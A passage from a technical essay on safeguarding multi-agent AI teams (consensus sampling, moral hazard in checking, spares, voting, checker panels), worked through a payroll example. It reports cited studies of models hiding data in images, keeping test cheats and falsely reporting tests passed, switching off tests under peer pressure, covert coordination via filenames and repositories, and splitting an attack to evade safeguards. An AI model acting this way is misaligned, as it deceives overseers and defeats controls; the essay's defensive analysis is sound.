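The safe models must also overlap, meaning that they give appreciable probability to the same outputs. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Models 1 and 2 in the example overlap by 0.4 + 0.39 = 0.79. If two of the three models are safe, the chance of abstaining after *R* tries is at most (1 − overlap/2)^*R*, whatever the third model does, which is 8.1% in the example. If the overlap were only 0.2, the designer would need 29 tries to guarantee a chance of abstaining below 5%, and the limit on risk would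 rise to 29 times the safe models' average.

Honest models can have almost no overlap on long answers. Suppose one model picks the first of two equally good wordings 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for one such choice, about 0.16 for 50 independent choices, and below 0.01 for 200. Real models may overlap somewhat more, because a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method. They expect the filter to suit yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas.

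The filter is as unlikely to release a uniquely good answer as a uniquely bad one. If X were a brilliant solution that only model 3 could find, the team would release it only 1.1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the only model to find a solution might also be the malicious one. The filter also does not protect against a fault that all the models share.

The main experiment on consensus sampling used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third produced images that hid a made-up credit card number. Consensus sampling never released an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one try, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

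The test was also easy in the most important respect, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. For that case, the method's formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for one, two, three and four tries. The results fit that prediction, but they don't show how often the method would abstain with models from different developers.

### Removing abstention

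*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to restore liveness with a method called Reliable Consensus Sampling. It begins in the same way but keeps a record of every rejected output. If all *R* tries fail, it picks one of the rejects:

1. Take the *s* rejected outputs that had the highest chances of release.
2. For each of them, add up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities that the models gave it.
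3. Return the output with the largest total.

The second step ignores the smallest probabilities, so a hostile model can't block a good answer by rating it as unlikely. But in the three-model example, this step can also return X. Suppose the five failed tries produced B once and X four times. The candidates are then B and X, with largest probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, so the method returns X. If we count repeated outputs separately, this final stage returns X about a quarter of the time. The overall chance of X rises from 1.1% to 2.3%, and the team never abstains.

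The method assumes that more than half the models are safe, that their outputs overlap appreciably and that every model provides its probabilities. Its limit on risk adds an extra term to the earlier limit, the chance that every try fails times the chance that the final stage then returns something unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible, which is reasonable when the models' outputs overlap a lot and the method makes many tries. But in the paper's simulations, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in more than 70% of runs. The new method presumably reached its final stage about as often, so the extra term can't have been negligible there.

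The unsafe models in the simulations were real models with altered probabilities. The simulations counted an answer as safe if it came from a safe model, without checking its content. In the table, the shares from unsafe models are 100% minus the paper's other figures.

| Simulated models | Ordinary: from safe models | Ordinary: abstains | Ordinary: from unsafe models | Reliable: from safe models | Reliable: from unsafe models |
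|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half safe, half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The paper reports a fivefold increase in its safety rate, which counts every abstention as a failure. The new method's answers were more likely to come from safe models, but it also released about twice as many answers from unsafe ones. Suppose an answer from a safe model earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and an answer from an unsafe model loses *c* points. The new method is then better if *c* is below about 6.7 with a safe majority, or below about 4 with colluding models. A payroll company with a clerk to handle unresolved cases would probably prefer the abstentions.

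### Whether members run the checks

A check protects the team only if a member carries it out. Checking takes time and tokens, and the benefit may go mostly to a teammate. Economists call this problem moral hazard: people tend to put too little effort into a task when they do all the work, others can't see how hard they try, and they get only part of the benefit.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested this with a two-agent game. Each agent chooses from several options, and one of the attractive ones is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. To check, that agent must pay a fee and give up a small reward for its own work. It can then post a warning before both agents choose. The team succeeds only if both agents pick their best safe option. At the standard fee, both agents do better if both check than if neither does.

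| Model | Chose to check | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 0% |

Eleven of the 14 open models succeeded less than 2% of the time. Unwillingness explains only part of this, because many replies broke the game's format, including about half of those from Muse Spark and Fable. Some small models also checked often but did not pass on what they learned.

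To isolate the incentive, Malenfant ran a second experiment in which a scripted partner always did its part, and varied the fee and the agent's share of the reward for team success. With a fee of 0.10 and a forgone reward of 0.35, an agent that checks gives up 0.45 points and gains the team 1 point. If the agent receives 40% of that point, it loses 0.05 by checking, although the team as a whole has a net gain of 0.55.

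GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when its share was slightly more than the points it spent on checking, and never when its share was slightly less. It had a perfect record in the first game, but it was also one of the quickest to stop when checking meant a net loss. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where doing so lost it points, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. All the models understood the payoffs almost perfectly, so they differed in how they acted on them. Fable's rate in the full game was only 27%, which suggests that designers should measure checking in the actual workflow. Agents at work rarely see such explicit payoffs, so these percentages may not carry over.

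Optimising for the team's score can nearly eliminate checking. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse Spark's instructions, and its success rate rose from 22% to 100% while its checking rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions worked because the option with the highest visible value in the game was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A second method used sets of cases that looked identical but had different hidden dangers, and gave credit for a check only if it improved the result in every one. With the instructions this method produced, Muse Spark always checked and always succeeded, with or without the pattern.

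Agents may also skip a check because nobody has clearly assigned it. *EAIR* (2026) describes a "verification vacuum", in which each agent's records list another agent as responsible and the case closes without anyone doing the check. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) suggests giving a single agent authority over the outcome. This makes responsibility clear, but the team depends heavily on that agent.

Ordinary software can enforce the check instead. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents verified one another's claims only when the protocol forced them to, for instance by automatically comparing two results. For the payroll team, the payment program could require two separate totals to match.

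## A worked design: where protection is worth buying

Requiring two totals to match protects only the last step of a payroll job. Suppose the company also uses agents to update its payroll program whenever a tax rule changes. A planner works out what has to change, a researcher finds the new rule, a programmer edits the program, and a tester runs it on past months. A releaser then installs it and sends the month's payments, which the company can't reverse.

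The figures for this team are invented or follow from these assumptions:

- Each step fails in 2% of jobs, and any failure spoils the job. The 2% leaves out mistakes that a later member catches in its normal work, such as a bug the tester finds.
- In half of the failures the member stops and everyone notices. In the other half it produces a wrong result that looks right.
- Half of the failures of each kind have a shared cause that hits every copy of the member, such as an outage at the model's supplier or an out-of-date web page.
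- Copies that go wrong for separate reasons give different answers, so they can't form a wrong majority.
- Ordinary software counts the votes and carries out the release, and it never fails.

Without protection, the job succeeds 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time. The company could instead run three copies of every member and take the majority answer at each step. If all failures were independent, at least two copies would fail at any given step in 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% of jobs, and the team would succeed 99.4% of the time. But shared causes make all three copies fail together at any given step in 1% of jobs, and separate failures add another 0.03%, so the team succeeds 0.9897⁵ = 95.0% of the time. Tripling still removes about half of the failures, but the company pays for 15 runs (each one agent doing one step) instead of five.

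### Four plans

The company compares four plans:

- **No protection.** Five members work in a chain.
- **A spare.** One standby agent continues from the saved progress of any member that stops, unless the same cause stops the spare too. For now, assume it does the step as reliably as a fresh member.
- **Triple everything.** Three copies do each step. The three releasers only prepare the payments, and software sends them once when two versions match.
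- **Varied checkers.** Three checkers running on different models examine the prepared release, and software sends it if at least two approve. As in the earlier example, each checker misses 20% of bad releases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half of each kind of mistake is common to all three, the panel passes 13.1% of bad releases and blocks 2.7% of good ones.

The last four columns of the table are percentages of jobs.

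| Plan | Runs | Delay, in steps | Correct release | Unfinished | Wrong release | Wrong release if one member is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5 | 5 | 90.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | nearly 100 |
| Spare | 5.05 | 5.05 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 4.8 | nearly 100 |
| Triple everything | 15 | 5, plus waiting for a match | 95.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Varied checkers | 8 | 6 | 88.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 13 or more |

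Tripling produces the most correct releases, and the checkers let through the fewest wrong ones. But with the checkers, a person has to handle 11.4% of jobs. Members stopped in 4.9% of all jobs, and the checkers rightly blocked 4.1% and wrongly blocked 2.4%.

A hostile programmer in either of the first two plans can put a false tax rate into the program and keep responding, so the spare never starts. One hostile copy among three can't win a vote alone, but it can side with any copy that makes a mistake, which raises wrong releases from 2.4% to 3.4%. In the checker plan, a hostile programmer gets at least 13% of its bad releases through, and probably more if it designs them to look right. A hostile checker does less damage. If it approves everything, wrong releases rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

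The 3.4% figure holds only if the attacker controls just one copy. A malicious instruction on a web page could hijack all three researchers if they all read that page, and then the vote would give no protection.

### How much harm a wrong release does

Suppose a correct release earns 1 point, an unfinished job earns nothing, each run costs 0.01 points and a wrong release loses *D* points. With no hostile members, 100 jobs earn:

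| Plan | *D* = 1 | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80.7 | 38.3 | −385 |
| Spare | 82.8 | 39.4 | −395 |
| Triple everything | 77.5 | 55.7 | −162 |
| Varied checkers | 79.3 | 73.8 | 18 |

Of these four, the spare is best when *D* is below about 1.8, and the checkers are best above that. Tripling is never best at this deduction per run, because its ten extra runs per job lose 10 points per 100 jobs. With no deduction for runs, tripling would be best when *D* is below about 3.9.

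The spare and the checkers deal with different failures, so the company can use both. The combination gives 90.2% correct releases, 9.2% unfinished jobs and 0.6% wrong releases, and takes about eight runs per job. It beats all four plans once *D* is above about 1.3. When *D* is above 130, even the combination loses more than it earns, so the company shouldn't let the team release anything without a person's approval.

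Under a stricter voting rule, where a single objection blocks the release, the checker plan's wrong releases would fall only from 0.62% to 0.48%, because the checkers share half of their misses. Correct releases would also fall, from 88.0% to 81.5%. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if *D* is above about 46.

Frequent attacks could make tripling the better choice. It gives fewer wrong releases than the checkers if a member is hostile in more than about 16% of jobs, assuming the checkers catch deliberate faults as often as accidental ones. If they never catch deliberate faults, the threshold falls to about 2%. The company therefore needs to know how often its checkers catch deliberate faults, which an ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure.

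### What a spare inherits

The spare may also be less reliable than a fresh member. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 240 teamwork tasks, 30 of which are takeovers. In a takeover, a new model continues from the messages and files of a weaker model that has already cheated on a test, gone along with misconduct or written a false record. The new model has to repair the work, tell the team and make no false claims about it.

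Five leading models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98%, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 64%.

Most of the failures involved code, and in 44 of the 56 failed coding takeovers the final program still contained the cheat. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the program would pass a faulty test. Opus recognised that the answer was wrong but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. Astra deleted the line and reported the failing test.

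Wu and colleagues also tried showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. Edited test files then survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but special-case code like that extra line still survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. In a pilot case outside the scored set, the earlier model had cut a test file from 15 checks to four. Astra, Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, which didn't have the original in their workspace, each handed in the shortened file and described it as unmodified. The payroll company should keep its tests where no member can edit them, and have software run the originals just before release.

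These results affect the calculation because a bad takeover turns a harmless stop into a wrong release. If the payroll spare succeeded 81% of the time and otherwise produced a wrong result, it would add about 1.9 correct releases and 0.5 wrong ones per 100 jobs. It would then do more harm than good once *D* was above about 3.4 without checkers, or about 25 with them. The 81% is probably too low for ordinary crashes, since a member that merely stops leaves no cheat behind.

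Even then, the spare has to find out what the member it replaces had already done. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 739 unfinished synthetic tasks with different records of the earlier work. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks when it was given only the latest messages, in 52.1% with a structured summary of the same length and in 57.9% with the full history. The full history worked best for all six models tested, but it gives the spare more text to read.

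The timing of a takeover also matters. *AgentBaton* (2026) studied planned handoffs from a capable model to a cheaper one and found that they tended to succeed once there was a working draft, some test results and a narrow problem left to solve. A crash can happen at any time, but the programmer can save its progress whenever it reaches such a point.

### Why safe members need not make a safe team

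Tripling and checking both rely on agents working separately, and agents don't always stay separate. Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes three cases. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test used filenames as a hidden message board and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories. And a hacking group got an espionage campaign past safeguards by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to separate Claude agents.

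Anderson concludes that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has. The espionage case supports this most clearly, because each agent's part of the work could look acceptable while the whole was an attack. The Hugging Face case is harder to interpret, because the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests.

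Anderson also warns that when one copy of a model misbehaves in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same, so the monitor should be a different model, ideally from a different family. The payroll team therefore has reason to give tripled members separate accounts and storage, and to choose checkers that don't run on the programmer's model.

Controlled tests also show that team size can matter. Wu and colleagues had a teammate ask Opus to approve switching off a required test. Opus agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when four or more backed the request. Fifteen neutral teammates had no such effect. In another test, one teammate had deleted evidence of a forbidden edit from its log. Opus and Fable sometimes opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion, and still made claims about all of them. This never happened with up to four teammates, but it happened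 in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with 16. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all 16 logs every time.

Tripling everything would create a team of 15, and any agent reviewing the others would then be in the range where Opus and Fable did worst. Whichever plan the company picks, software can record which files a checker opens and reject any approval that covers files the checker didn't open.

### Controls in practice, and what they cost

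*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Australian government commissioned from Gradient Institute, lists many controls that would suit this team. One of its main recommendations is structured handoffs, in which agents pass on a form with required fields instead of free text. In its example, a contractor asks for a trip to Sydney, and the booking agent, working from free text, assumes the traveller is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the agent had received a form, it would have seen that the departure airport was blank and asked for it.

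The report also recommends hiding members' answers from one another until they have voted, and checking the final result against the original request. Automated rules can handle reversible actions, but a person should review irreversible ones, which in the payroll team means the release.

Another control is to label shared files with their origin. The report describes a public experiment in which the model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with its name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. These agents ran on models from different companies, so using different models didn't prevent the mistake on its own.

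The report's chapter on teams run by a single organisation doesn't quantify the trade-offs of these controls, but other studies have measured them for some similar controls. The inspector that Huang and colleagues tested needed about one extra model call per message, and Chen found that mixing models often meant using weaker members. When Zhou and colleagues had agents refetch evidence only if it looked wrong, fault-free runs needed no extra web requests for fetching.

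*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compared three-agent chains with and without structured handoffs, using models that are now old. Adding structure changed accuracy by between −2 and +36 percentage points. But a structured chain of three copies of the strongest model beat one copy working alone by at most 1.1 points, while using three model calls instead of one. Structured handoffs are a good way to repair a weak chain, but that is not a reason to build a chain in the first place.

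These controls also fix different failures, so a company that bought only one would still have the failures the other fixes. In one set of tests by Zhou and colleagues, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates recovered 67.9% of 106 failures. Checking and refetching evidence recovered the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

The least certain part of the combined plan is the amount of human review it needs. The plan leaves about nine jobs in every hundred for a person, not counting reviews of the releases that the checkers approve. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum workload per reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. Too much work then causes a visible delay instead of an unnoticed loss of attention, but the company still has to measure how long a careful review takes.

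### Testing the design

Before the team handles real payments, the company can test it on past and invented rule changes for which it knows the correct payments. Software should record the payments instead of sending them. Each test needs a matching run without a fault, in which the company also counts runs and unfinished jobs and measures delay.

1. Stop each member in turn, halfway through its step, and leave it stopped. Check that the spare takes over, uses the saved progress and doesn't repeat finished work.
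2. Damage the messages at each handoff. Delete one, delay one past its deadline, remove a required field and change a fact.
3. Replace each member with one that is plausible but wrong. The researcher might report a tax rate of 24% instead of 20%, in the usual format and with a convincing explanation. A faulty checker might approve everything. Then have someone try deliberately to get a bad release past the checkers.
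4. Count silent failures by comparing every release with the known answer, whether or not any agent raised an alarm.

For step 3, the company can borrow a method from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which changed the values that tools returned without triggering an error message. It moved numbers by 20–60%, dropped items from lists or replaced fields. The company should also confirm that each fault happened. In 226 of the paper's 1,920 trials, the planned fault never occurred, often because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Counting those trials as successes would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

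The company should use its own jobs for these tests, because the most damaging fault varies with the work. In the flat teams that Zhou and colleagues tested, altered facts caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software tasks. Missing content caused 53.0% of the shopping tasks and all of the software tasks to fail.

Silent failures take the most effort to find. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 of them in 1,030 recorded runs of coding agents, where code could pass its tests and still be insecure. A correct final result can also hide errors. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams completed every task despite injected faults, but in 97.2% of runs an agent accepted wrong evidence along the way. The payroll company should therefore inspect the handoffs as well as the payments.

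It should also compare the installed program with the one the tester approved. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system and found that the failures that stayed hidden longest were in the gaps between components, such as the gap between stored code and the running system.

To show with 95% confidence that wrong releases are as rare as the design predicts, the company would need to run about 490 test jobs without one. These tests would cover only accidental failures and the attacks the testers thought to try, because a hostile member can behave correctly during testing, as Sun and Wang proved. The company can limit how much such a member could take by having the payment software cap each month's total payments and hold any unusually large payment for a person to approve.
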